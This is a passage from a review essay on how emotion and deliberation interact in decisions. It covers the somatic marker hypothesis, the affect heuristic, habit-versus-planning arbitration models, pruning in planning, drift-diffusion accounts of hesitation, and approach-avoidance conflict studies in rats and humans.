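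Later studies have confirmed that sweating and good play are connected, but not strongly. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating in advance and performance, which means that sweating accounts for about 5% of the differences in how well people play. Researchers reported following standard procedures in few of the studies reviewed. The correlation also doesn't show that sweating helps, because a player who already knows that deck B contains a $1,250 loss has good reason to sweat when she reaches for it.

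A 2006 review by Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reached a similar view. It concluded that players can work out the payoffs by thinking, that the bodily measurements can be interpreted in several ways, and that there was little evidence that signals from the body cause better choices. The reviewers considered the theory elegant but thought it needed more support. The as-if loop makes that support hard to obtain. If people who had lost all sensation from their bodies played badly, that would support the hypothesis, but if they played well, Damasio could answer that their brains had simulated the missing signals. To make the hypothesis testable, its defenders have to look for that simulation in the brain.

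*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds the objection that healthy players differ a good deal in their strategies, which makes normal play harder to define. It also reports that defenders argue none of these problems is fatal and other kinds of data support the hypothesis.

### Why the patients lose

The patients are better evidence for Damasio's view. Some of them knew which decks were bad and still chose from them, and asking better questions about what they knew can't explain that.

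There is another explanation, however. Because the $100 decks start so well, a player has to learn to like them and then change her mind. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble with this kind of change even in very simple tasks. Fellows and Farah found that such patients learned as easily as anyone else which of two choices paid, but had difficulty when the experimenters swapped the payoffs. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards in the Iowa decks so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, but kept the payoffs otherwise the same, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

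This result is hard to explain with a broad version of the somatic marker hypothesis. If the patients couldn't mark any option as bad in advance, they should have done badly in the rearranged game too. In reply to such arguments, Bechara and colleagues said that changing one's mind requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that some patients handle simple swaps but still fail the gambling task. In the original game, the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but they return to it sooner and more often. A mathematical model of their choices suggests that they rely on the latest result instead of all the results so far.

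The reply preserves the hypothesis, but if "somatic marker" covers any signal that stops a person from repeating a choice, the hypothesis becomes a much weaker claim about feelings or the body. Evidence for a bodily theory would have to show that the stop signal passes through the body or a simulation of it, and difficulty with swapped payoffs doesn't show that.

But Bechara and colleagues reasonably asked why, if sweating is merely a result of knowing that a deck is bad, the patients who knew this didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that the brain damage might have cut the connections from knowledge to both behaviour and sweating. On their account, a healthy player's knowledge that the deck is bad makes her both sweat and avoid it. On Damasio's account, the bodily signal is part of what makes her avoid it. Both accounts explain why a patient might neither sweat nor avoid the deck.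 To choose between them, an experimenter would have to change the bodily signal without changing the player's knowledge, and see whether her choices changed.

The task also records which cards people choose but not whether they can bring themselves to choose, which is the half of E.V.R.'s trouble that Sutskever found so striking. A patient who quickly takes card after card from deck B is choosing badly, but isn't indecisive like the man with the diary.

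### One feeling, two judgements

Some psychologists drew a more modest idea from Damasio's work, one that doesn't require any signal from the body. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues distinguish "risk as feelings", a fast and intuitive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. They call relying on feelings in this way the affect heuristic. Affect means a person's good or bad feeling about something, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Someone judging how dangerous nuclear power is, for example, may consult her feelings about it, which is much easier than studying accident rates.

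If people use their gut feelings to make judgements, the same feeling should shape their answers to quite different questions. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used this idea to explain why people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together to some extent, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people who like a technology tend to rate it as safe and useful, while people who dislike it tend to rate it as dangerous and useless.

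People might instead reason about whether a technology is good on balance and give that answer to whichever question they are asked. To separate this explanation from one based on feelings, Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure, which should leave them less time to reason and make them rely more on feeling.

In this experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. Half had a time limit of 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each student, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

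The difference of about 0.45 standard deviations is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value was 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.1. A second analysis, which looked at each item across students, found a larger gap, with average correlations of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The time pressure was mild. Students with no time limit spent only about a second more on each rating, which is too little for much more analysis.

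### Changing one judgement by changing the other

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave American students a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students' average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits.

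This is the experiment that Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated, with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They didn't repeat the time-pressure experiment, so their success does nothing to show that haste makes people rely more on feeling. They gave people the same texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and measured how far the rating that the text didn't mention moved:

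| What people read | Rating the text didn't mention | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes matched the affect heuristic's predictions. The heuristic also predicts that people who learn that a technology has little benefit will see it as riskier, but they didn't. Efendić and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people may know that technologies with little benefit are seldom allowed to be very dangerous.

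The effect also looks stronger in the usual summary than it is for individuals. Across the twelve combinations of technology and text, the correlation between changes in the two ratings was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.75 in the original experiment. But each combination is a single data point that summarizes a whole group. In that original experiment, only half of the attempts to change a rating with a text succeeded. When one did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved in the opposite direction 23%.

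Efendić and colleagues make clear that their replication does not show that feelings cause the effect either. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that information about risk changed judgements of benefit by changing people's feelings. People may instead give their ratings by taking "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". To show that feelings cause the effect, an experimenter would have to change them without giving people any new information. The closest the replication came was measuring the American participants' mood. Judgements of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed among participants in a more pleasant mood, but the experiment did not manipulate mood, and few participants felt bad.

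A later study of time pressure casts some doubt on the idea that feeling serves as a shortcut. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues compared choices that arouse strong feelings with choices that don't. People were already known to use different strategies for the two kinds, and to differ in how well they decide and how much they avoid risk. If people fall back on feeling because thinking takes too long, time pressure should widen these differences. Instead, it left the difference in strategies unchanged and slightly reduced the differences in decision quality and risk avoidance. Philips and colleagues conclude that limits on thinking don't explain these differences. Their task was not the one Finucane and colleagues used, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that people may follow strong feelings even when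 they have time to think.

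## When feeling gives way to deliberation

Researchers call the process that determines whether feeling or deliberation guides a choice arbitration. Time pressure can't be the only factor, since people may follow their feelings even when they have plenty of time, or stop to think even when they're in a hurry. Much of what researchers know about arbitration comes from experiments in which rats press levers.

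### Food the rat no longer wants

A rat might press a food lever for one of two reasons, which Drummond and Niv (2024) trace to the psychologists Tolman and Thorndike. In Tolman's account, the rat wants food and expects the lever to produce it. In Thorndike's, past rewards have tied the response to the situation, so being near the lever is enough to make the rat press it. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less when it is full or when the lever stops producing food, whereas in Thorndike's account neither change should make much difference at first.

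*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the usual test. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and collect a food pellet from a tray. Experimenters then feed it pellets until it wants no more, or pair the pellets with illness, and put it back with the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't use new ones to learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

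After moderate training, rats press a lever much less for food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Tolman's account therefore fits the early behaviour and Thorndike's the later, with two exceptions. Rats that have learned two different actions for two different foods still work less for the unwanted food after extensive training. Extensively trained rats also make the last step, going to the food tray, less often when they no longer want the food, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this weaker.

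Brain damage can also change which system controls behavior. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits, keep adjusting to the food's value however long they have trained. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats press the lever for food they don't want. Evidently, each system can take over when the other is damaged.

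These experiments are better evidence about stored values than about emotions. Rolls would say that an overtrained rat has a habit, which may involve little emotion. The experiments are still relevant because an agent with emotional shortcuts must also decide when to rely on what it has stored.

### Following the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates an action's value in two ways, by planning and by looking up a stored value, and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. If planning gives an action a value of 5, give or take 1, and the stored value is 8, give or take 3, the brain uses 5, even though 8 is higher.

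Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's true value, which is different from risk. A bet on a fair coin is risky, but someone who knows the coin is fair can be quite certain what the bet is worth on average.

Planning is more certain early in training because a planner makes better use of each experience. Once a rat discovers that the tray contains food, a planner can immediately work out that anything leading to the tray is valuable. This information spreads through stored values only one step at a time, which is why the walker's first snakebite didn't affect V(bend) until her second walk.

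After long training, this advantage matters less, and the error that each extra step of planning adds matters more. Looking up a stored value adds no such error. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so its stored value eventually becomes more certain than the estimate from planning. Going to the tray is only one step away, so planning remains more certain. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, which harms stored values more than planning.

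In simulations, this rule reproduced the main pattern of results. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because Daw and colleagues were trying to explain when each system takes control, not to predict exact rates of pressing.

### When planning is worth the time

The rule based on uncertainty leaves out the time that planning takes. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule that includes it. An agent should plan before valuing an action only if:

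expected gain from knowing the action's true value > average reward per second × seconds of planning

The right-hand side is what the agent could have earned in the time it spends planning. If it earns 2 points a second on average and planning takes 3 seconds, it gives up 6 points to plan, so planning is worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than 6 points.

The expected gain from planning depends on whether it could change the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has to take one of two paths. It knows the left path is worth 20, and the right path has averaged 16 in its past experience, so without planning it goes left.

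| Possible true values of the right path | Expected gain from finding out | Plan at a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 16 | 0 | No |
| 4 or 28, equally likely | ½ × (28 − 20) = 4 | No |
| −8 or 40, equally likely | ½ × (40 − 20) = 10 | Yes |

If the right path turns out to have the lower of its two possible values, the agent goes left, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. It gains only when it changes its choice.

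The two rules can disagree. Suppose the left path is worth 100 and the right path is worth somewhere between −20 and 40. The stored value of the right path is very uncertain, so Daw's rule would favour planning if planning gave a more certain estimate. Under Keramati's rule, the agent wouldn't plan, because even at 40 the right path would be worth less than the left.

How much reward an agent gives up by thinking also depends on its surroundings. If its earnings fall to 1 point a second, it gives up only 3 points by planning for 3 seconds, so planning that would gain it 4 points becomes worthwhile. An agent should therefore think less when rewards come quickly. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate, so a change in that level could shift control between habit and planning. Stress also shifts rats and people towards habit, perhaps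 because it makes time seem more valuable.

Keramati's rule can explain why a well-trained rat with two equally good actions remains sensitive to the value of its food. As far as the rat can tell, either action might be better, so finding out which one is could still change its choice. Daw and colleagues explain the same result differently: the rat's experience is spread thinly across the two actions. We therefore can't use this result to choose between the rules. Unlike theirs, however, Keramati's rule also explains reaction times, such as why animals take longer to choose when they have more options.

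An agent that had to think hard about whether to think would save no effort. Keramati and colleagues therefore use a quick formula that calculates the expected gain from planning using only the stored values and their uncertainty. The drawback is that the agent can't be prompted to plan by information that hasn't yet affected those values, such as spoken instructions, which is the example they give. When the ranger tells the walker that the snake has gone, V(bend) does not change. If her experience has made her quite certain of that value, the calculated gain from planning is close to zero, and she keeps avoiding the bend even though planning would now help.

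The rule also relies on the simplifying assumption that planning reveals an action's true value. A real planner can think for 3 seconds and still get the wrong answer, so the rule overstates the value of planning whenever the planner has poor information.

### Approach and withdrawal

In addition to planning and stored values for actions, *Models of morality* describes a Pavlovian system, which promotes approach to good things and withdrawal from bad ones. These Pavlovian responses are built in, and a prediction of something good or bad triggers them whether or not they help. They usually do help, because animals get food by going towards it. To distinguish a Pavlovian response from a sensible choice, an experimenter needs a situation where going towards food is a mistake.

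In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks that had learned to eat from a cup in a narrow runway. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a chick that walked 1 centimetre towards the cup ended up 1 centimetre further from it. To eat, it had to walk away and let the cup catch up. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further towards it.

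Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others the chick's entire visible surroundings moved with it.

| | Successful trials, food moves twice as far as the chick | Successful trials, food moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moves | 35% | 99% |
| All the surroundings move | 22% | 94% |

Chicks that had to walk away from the food to get it mostly chased it down the runway. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the failures weren't due to weak legs or lack of appetite.

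Researchers often cite the chick's behaviour as a Pavlovian failure, but Hershberger thought the chick was deliberately trying to bring the food closer and used what it saw to correct its movements. Because his apparatus reversed the effect of each movement, every correction increased the error, as when a thermostat is wired backwards and turns up the heating in a hot room.

Pigeons keep pecking a light that predicts food even when every peck cancels the food. Reversed feedback can't explain this, because the pigeons see normally. The pecking doesn't seem to require past success either. Newly hatched chicks that experimenters had always force-fed, and so had never obtained food by approaching it, still pecked at a lit key that signalled food.

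People have similar trouble in laboratory games that vary the required action independently of whether the player can win or lose money. After one picture, the player must press a button to win money, and after another, she must keep still to win it. After two other pictures, she must press or keep still, respectively, to avoid losing money. People tend to do well when they have to press to win or keep still to avoid a loss. They find it harder to keep still to win or press to avoid a loss, although pressing the button is equally easy in every case.

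### Plans that stop at a loss

The chicks' response affected how they moved, but a similar response can affect a plan that someone is only imagining. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 people a game with six boxes on a screen. Two buttons moved the player from each box to one of two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The gains were 140 or 20, and the losses were 20 or a larger amount that depended on the player's group. Players had to make between two and eight moves and finish with as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

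With eight moves there are 256 sequences, so it helps to abandon unpromising ones early, which is called pruning. Huys and colleagues suspected that people prune by reflex whenever they imagine a large loss, regardless of what might follow.

To test this, they varied how much income the reflex would cost players. For 15 people the large loss was 140, and an equally good route always avoided it, so pruning (ignoring everything beyond the loss) did no harm. The loss was 100 for another 16 people and 70 for another 15, and in both groups some of the best routes went through the loss to reach a gain of 140. These two groups pruned about as much as the first, though they should have pruned less if people pruned only when it was harmless. The group with the smallest loss gave up the most income by pruning.

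Disliking losses more than liking gains doesn't by itself explain why people passed up such a route. Huys and colleagues found that people treated losses as only about 1.4 times as bad as equal gains were good. Suppose the route loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70. At that rate, a player who counts both moves feels the loss as 98 and still values the route at 42. She would have to feel the loss as 210, three times its real size, to value the route at −70, as a player who stops at the loss does.

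They reached their conclusion by comparing mathematical models of how players might choose. A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their moves. The best model, which included extra pruning after large losses, predicted 91%. By its estimates, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking after a large loss than after any other move.

The best model also had to include a pull towards boxes that had led to rewards before. From one box, a player could lose 20 by moving to a second box, then collect 140 on her next move. With two or more moves left, people rightly did this 90% of the time. With only one move left, they couldn't collect the 140, and the other button offered a gain of 20, but they still made the losing move about 40% of the time. Like the chicks, they approached something associated with a reward even when doing so didn't help them.

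Players could accept a large loss to reach a larger gain when the route took only three moves, but they often missed the same route when it came at the end of a longer sequence. We would expect this if pruning serves to make planning manageable, although Huys and colleagues note that a fixed tendency to prune, with no adjustment for difficulty, can produce the same pattern in this game.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the kind of shortcut in which an evaluation determines what deliberation covers. The players were certainly planning, since a model based on habit alone did far worse than one based on looking ahead. The imagined loss arose during their planning, rather than before it or in place of it, and determined which parts of the future they went on to consider.

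It is less clear whether pruning counts as emotion. Huys and colleagues inferred it from players' choices and didn't ask what players felt when they imagined losing 70 points. They did give players a mood questionnaire, and those with more symptoms of mild depression tended to prune more after large losses. However, all the players were healthy, and pruning wasn't related to neuroticism, a known risk factor for depression. Huys and colleagues thought the brain chemical serotonin might drive pruning. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* extended the research to depressed patients but included no chemical measurements that could test this explanation.

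### Feelings that start deliberation

An imagined loss can stop someone from thinking further, but other feelings seem to make people think more. The psychologist Valerie Thompson studied one she called the feeling of rightness, a person's sense that their first answer is correct. In her studies, people give a quick answer and rate how right it feels, and can then reconsider the problem for as long as they like. The weaker the feeling, the more likely they are to reconsider.

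The feeling that an answer is right partly reflects how easily it came to mind. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports two experiments that varied how quickly people could enter an answer after thinking of it. As the title indicates, the feeling is influenced by how easily people think of the answer, not how easily they enter it. This makes the feeling an unreliable guide to whether the answer is correct. In the puzzle about the bat and the ball, the wrong answer, "10 cents", comes to mind at once, so it feels right and people have little reason to check it.

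If deliberation starts only when slow thinking detects that an intuition needs checking, slow thinking must already be running before anything has triggered it. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation*, a preprint, calls this a paradox and proposes that when a problem produces two quick answers that disagree, the disagreement can trigger deliberation without any slow thinking beforehand.

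De Neys, Moyens and Vansteenwegen (2010), in *Feeling we're biased*, asked whether people who give a tempting wrong answer fail to notice that it conflicts with logic, or notice but fail to resist it. They measured bodily arousal while people reasoned and found that it rose when intuition and logic conflicted. This suggests that people register the conflict in some way even when they answer wrongly.

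*Reasoning does hurt*, a newer study by Cédric Cortial, Jérôme Prado and Serge Caparos in the journal *Thinking & Reasoning*, goes further and treats doubt as the emotion that makes people deliberate. In the experiments, which Petrova (2026) described in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, people judged whether arguments were valid. One argument was that all primates have legs and humans have legs, so humans are primates. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make birds primates.

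In the first experiment, hundreds of people had ten seconds for each argument. When logic conflicted with what they knew about the world, they made more mistakes and reported feeling more blocked, confused and uncomfortable. In the second experiment, participants had to give a first answer in under three seconds, then rate their doubt and how calm or restless they felt. They then saw the same argument again with no time limit.

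Participants who felt more doubt spent longer on the second attempt, were more likely to change their answer and more often said that they had reflected. Mild doubt tended to lead to a brief search for reasons to keep the first answer. So even when a feeling prompts people to deliberate, they may use the time to defend what they already think.

These results show that doubt and deliberation go together, but not that doubt causes deliberation. A hard problem might feel unpleasant and also take longer to solve, without the feeling causing the delay. Participants also rated their own arousal, whereas De Neys and colleagues had measured it physiologically. A better test would change people's confidence while keeping the problem the same. *What makes us think it through?*, a preprint, comes close. In four experiments, about 1,200 people received manipulated feedback on their performance on reasoning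 problems, and the preprint reports evidence for a link between confidence and deliberation.

Even if low confidence makes people think, it need not be an emotion. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes a theory in which people continually monitor how certain they are and change their approach when certainty is low. Monitoring one's own mental processes and using the result to control them is called metacognition. It could work without discomfort, just as Keramati's rule compares a gain with a cost without feeling. If discomfort matters in its own right, two people with equal confidence but unequal discomfort should think for different lengths of time.

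### When the shortcut misleads

Stored values go wrong most obviously when the world changes. *Models of morality* explains that they are misleading when an action that has usually turned out well now turns out badly. A Londoner visiting Paris may look right before stepping into the road, as she has safely done for thirty years. Her long experience makes the error dangerous, because looking right feels correct and nothing prompts her to think again.

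An agent can also keep pursuing an outcome that no longer matters to it, as the overtrained rats do. Someone who took extra shifts to pay off a debt may keep accepting them long after she has paid it, because saying yes has come to feel responsible. Her needs have changed but her surroundings haven't, and the stored value contains no information about which need the shifts were meant to serve.

Rare events can make stored values inaccurate even when neither the world nor the agent's needs change. Suppose a snake bites the walker on one walk in a hundred, and each bite is worth −1,000, so the path is worth −10 on average. A walker who has used it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having been bitten, in which case her stored value is 0 and she is too relaxed. If she is then bitten, a learning rate of 0.5 takes the value to −500, and she is much too frightened for the next few walks.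 Each safe walk halves the value, so after six of them it is about −8, which is milder than the true average, and she is too relaxed again until the next bite.

A lower learning rate would help with this. At 0.01, if the snake bit her on exactly every hundredth walk, her stored value would eventually stay between about −6 and −16. However, she would need about 69 safe walks to lose half her fear if the ranger then removed the snake. A learning rate that suits rare dangers is therefore slow to adapt when the surroundings change, and no single rate is best for both.

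The walker can avoid this trade-off by planning if she knows the odds. If she is told that one walk in a hundred ends in a bite, she can multiply the bite's value of −1,000 by 1/100 and get −10 without being bitten. But she has to stop to do the calculation, and after 50 quiet walks she probably won't feel enough doubt to do so.

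## What makes people and animals hesitate

Hesitation is a delay or wavering before an agent commits itself, and it comes from conflict or uncertainty inside the agent. Doubt about a quick answer can cause it, but so can several other things that look much the same from outside. Suppose the walker stops on the path for a few seconds, with a thin curved shape ahead of her. Her pause could have any of four causes:

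| Why she stops | What would get her moving |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence: it is dusk, and she can't tell whether the shape is a snake | A torch |
| Conflict between approach and avoidance: it is plainly a snake, and her lunch is in a hut beyond it | Less hunger, or a less dangerous snake |
| A raised standard for commitment: it is probably a stick, but she has her small daughter with her and wants to be surer than usual | Sending the child back |
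| Defensive freezing: her body stopped before she had chosen anything | The threat going away, or coming so close that she runs |

A pause can have more than one cause, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart. For example, if a walker hesitates in the dark and a torch makes no difference to the pause, the walker wasn't waiting for better evidence.

### Waiting for enough evidence

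The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence. For the walker, signs of a snake push the total x up and signs of a stick push it down. The total starts at 0, and she commits herself when it reaches +a ("snake") or −a ("stick"). In each short interval dt it changes by:

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average strength of the evidence per second. The term dW is a random nudge with a mean of 0 and a variance of dt, and s sets how large these nudges are. They explain how she can reach the wrong boundary. Researchers usually set s to 1, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, so that v measures the signal relative to the noise. If the shape really is a snake, v is positive, and two formulas follow:

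mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the evidence is strong, tanh is close to 1 and the decision takes about a/v seconds, which is just distance divided by speed. With s = 1, the formulas give:

| Situation | Threshold a | Drift v | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 1 | 2 | 0.48 s | 98% |
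| Dusk | 1 | 0.2 | 0.99 s | 60% |
| Dusk, with the child | 2 | 0.2 | 3.8 s | 69% |
| Good light, with the child | 2 | 2 | 1.0 s | 99.97% |

The walker pauses for about a second both when she is alone at dusk and when she is with her daughter in good light. But she is right only 60% of the time at dusk and almost always in good light with her daughter. The length of a pause alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence was weak or her standard for deciding was high, but length and accuracy together can.

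In the drift-diffusion model, weak evidence alone doesn't make anyone hesitate forever. If the evidence is perfectly balanced (v = 0), the mean decision time is a²/s², or 1 second for a threshold of 1, because the noise eventually carries the total to one boundary or the other. A donkey that decided this way would soon choose between two equal piles of hay, unlike the donkey in the philosophers' story, which starves between them because it has no reason to prefer either.

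*Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* reports that the simple version of the model is incompatible with data from both humans and rats. It implies that wrong choices take as long as right ones, whereas real errors may be slower or faster. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that researchers can account for slow errors by letting the drift vary from one trial to the next. The model also needs a source of evidence. The source is obvious when someone is peering at a shape, but less so when she is choosing between two holidays. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, suggest that she may then be drawing her samples from memory.

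A higher threshold is worth the wait only when enough is at stake. At dusk, doubling the threshold adds 2.8 seconds to the decision and raises accuracy by 9 percentage points. By Keramati's reasoning about planning, the delay should be weighed against what the agent could have earned in that time. At 2 points a second, waiting is worthwhile only if being right is worth at least about 62 points more than being wrong. So even an agent without emotions would have a reason to hesitate longer over important choices.

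### The brain's brake

The subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, seems to raise the amount of evidence needed for a decision when options conflict. The neuroscientist Michael Frank proposed that it briefly holds back every response, which gives evidence time to build up. Surgeons implant electrodes there to relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with electrical stimulation. Because the stimulation also disrupts the nucleus's normal ability to hold back responses, researchers can turn the stimulator on and off to compare how the same person decides with and without that ability.

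Frank, Samanta and colleagues used this method in *Hold your horses* (2007), with a task in which people learn by trial and error how often each of several symbols wins, then choose between new pairs. A choice between symbols that win 80% and 30% of the time involves little conflict, while a choice between 80% and 70% involves a lot. According to the summary in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, healthy older people, patients who had not had the operation, and patients with the stimulator off all slowed down for the high-conflict pairs. But patients with the stimulator on chose faster when conflict was high than when it was low.

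Weak evidence can't explain this result. Symbols that win almost equally often should produce a lower drift, and a lower drift with the same threshold always means a slower choice. The walker would have to lower her threshold from 1 to just under 0.7 to decide faster at dusk than in good light, and her accuracy would drop from 60% to about 57%. The patients sped up most when both symbols usually won, which suggests that two attractive options make people choose faster unless something restrains them. Parkinson's medication didn't affect this kind of impulsiveness, but it impaired learning from bad outcomes.

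Brown University (2011) announced a follow-up study indicating that parts of the brain work together to allow more time for difficult decisions. James Cavanagh, Frank and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 17 patients. With the stimulator off, a stronger slow rhythm over the middle of the frontal cortex was associated with a higher decision threshold in high-conflict choices. Stimulation reversed this relationship. The frontal cortex may therefore detect the conflict, while the subthalamic nucleus delays the choice.

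The brake probably controls only some kinds of caution. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, found impulsive responses when patients had to act quickly. But *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* reports that neither treatment affected how 20 patients performed on a slower task, in which a person draws beads one at a time and decides when to stop and say which jar they came from. When patients had both treatments together, only their control of movements got worse. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* adds that stimulation can cut deliberation short, yet disorders of impulse control, such as compulsive gambling, become less common after the surgery. The evidence for a subthalamic brake is therefore better for pauses of about a second than for decisions that take days, such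 as whether to accept a job.

### Wanting and fearing the same thing

In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller studied what happens when one place is both attractive and frightening, as when a hungry rat has received food and electric shocks at the end of the same alley. Such rats often ran part of the way, stopped and wavered. To explain this, Miller proposed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow stronger as the rat gets closer, but that avoidance grows faster. Judson Brown supported the idea by putting harnesses on rats and measuring how hard they pulled. Their pull away from a place where they had been shocked weakened with distance more sharply than their pull towards food.

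Suppose that when a rat is d metres from the food and the shock, the food pulls it closer with a strength of 10 − d and the shock pushes it away with a strength of 16 − 3d. These are equal at 3 metres, where both have a strength of 7. Farther away, the pull is stronger and the rat advances. Closer in, the push is stronger and it retreats, so it keeps returning to the same spot. If the rat gets hungrier and the pull becomes 12 − d, it stops at 2 metres, where both have a strength of 10. The hungrier rat gets closer to the food but is in a more intense conflict there.

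This kind of hesitation can last longer than a drift-diffusion decision can. When a rat is midway between two piles of food, any small step towards one strengthens its preference for that pile, so the tie soon breaks. In Miller's alley, every step forward weakens the rat's resolve, so waiting longer doesn't help unless its hunger or fear changes.

Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton proposed that the brain has a "behavioural inhibition system" that detects when two goals are incompatible. In their theory, the system then halts the current behaviour, raises arousal and starts a search for more information about the danger. It also gives more weight to possible bad outcomes, which tends to favour retreat. They considered an animal afraid if it only wants to get away from a danger, and anxious if it also has a reason to move towards it. Drugs that relieve anxiety make rats less cautious in tests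 of this conflict, and so does damage to the hippocampus, the brain region central to the theory.

*Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2014) describes a human version of the test, played on a screen. Players moved around a grid collecting tokens worth money while a predator slept in one corner. The opposite corner was safe. If the predator woke and caught a player, she lost every token collected in that round. The colour of the frame showed which of three predators was present. Players had to learn from experience how likely each predator was to catch them, and the chances were 20%, 50% and 80%.

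Three experiments with 68 healthy volunteers gave the same pattern. When the predator was more dangerous, people kept further away from it, spent more time in the safe corner, moved more slowly outside it and collected tokens at a lower rate. The differences grew as each round went on and players had more to lose.

Bach and colleagues accept that most of the adjustments to threat might simply maximise reward. For example, if fetching one more token carries a 5% risk of losing everything, it is worth fetching only while the player holds fewer than 19. Late in a round, however, players barely distinguished the medium threat from the high one, which the standard theory of rational choice doesn't predict.

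Bach and colleagues scanned 19 of the volunteers and found that activity in the front part of the left hippocampus rose with the level of threat. They also tested seven epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage against 12 healthy people. The patients spent less time in the safe corner and were increasingly less cautious as a round went on. When the predator woke, it caught them 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the healthy group. Overall, the patients estimated the threat levels about as well as the healthy group, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain their boldness. They also picked up more tokens before the predator woke. They earned less than the healthy group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

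Seven patients is a small sample, and all of them took epilepsy drugs that might reduce anxiety. Some may also have had slight damage to the amygdala. Even if the hippocampus is responsible, its role remains unclear. *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict* distinguishes between detecting a conflict, inhibiting behaviour and seeking more information. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* also considers that the hippocampus might represent the threat or suppress information about the reward. A patient who had lost any of these abilities might linger near the predator.

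### Looking both ways

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes hesitates, stopping to turn its head towards one path and then the other before it goes on. Psychologists in the 1930s named this "vicarious trial and error" because they thought the rat was trying out the paths in thought. *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) contrasts these pauses with times when the rat goes straight through, as if it had already decided.

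For decades nobody could check what happened in the rat's brain during the pause, but recordings from place cells made this possible. Each of these cells in the hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers who know the spots can decode a location from the pattern of firing. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this while rats stood at a fork. The decoded location swept ahead of the rat down one path and then down the other. The rat's brain was representing places the rat might go, which is what planning would require.

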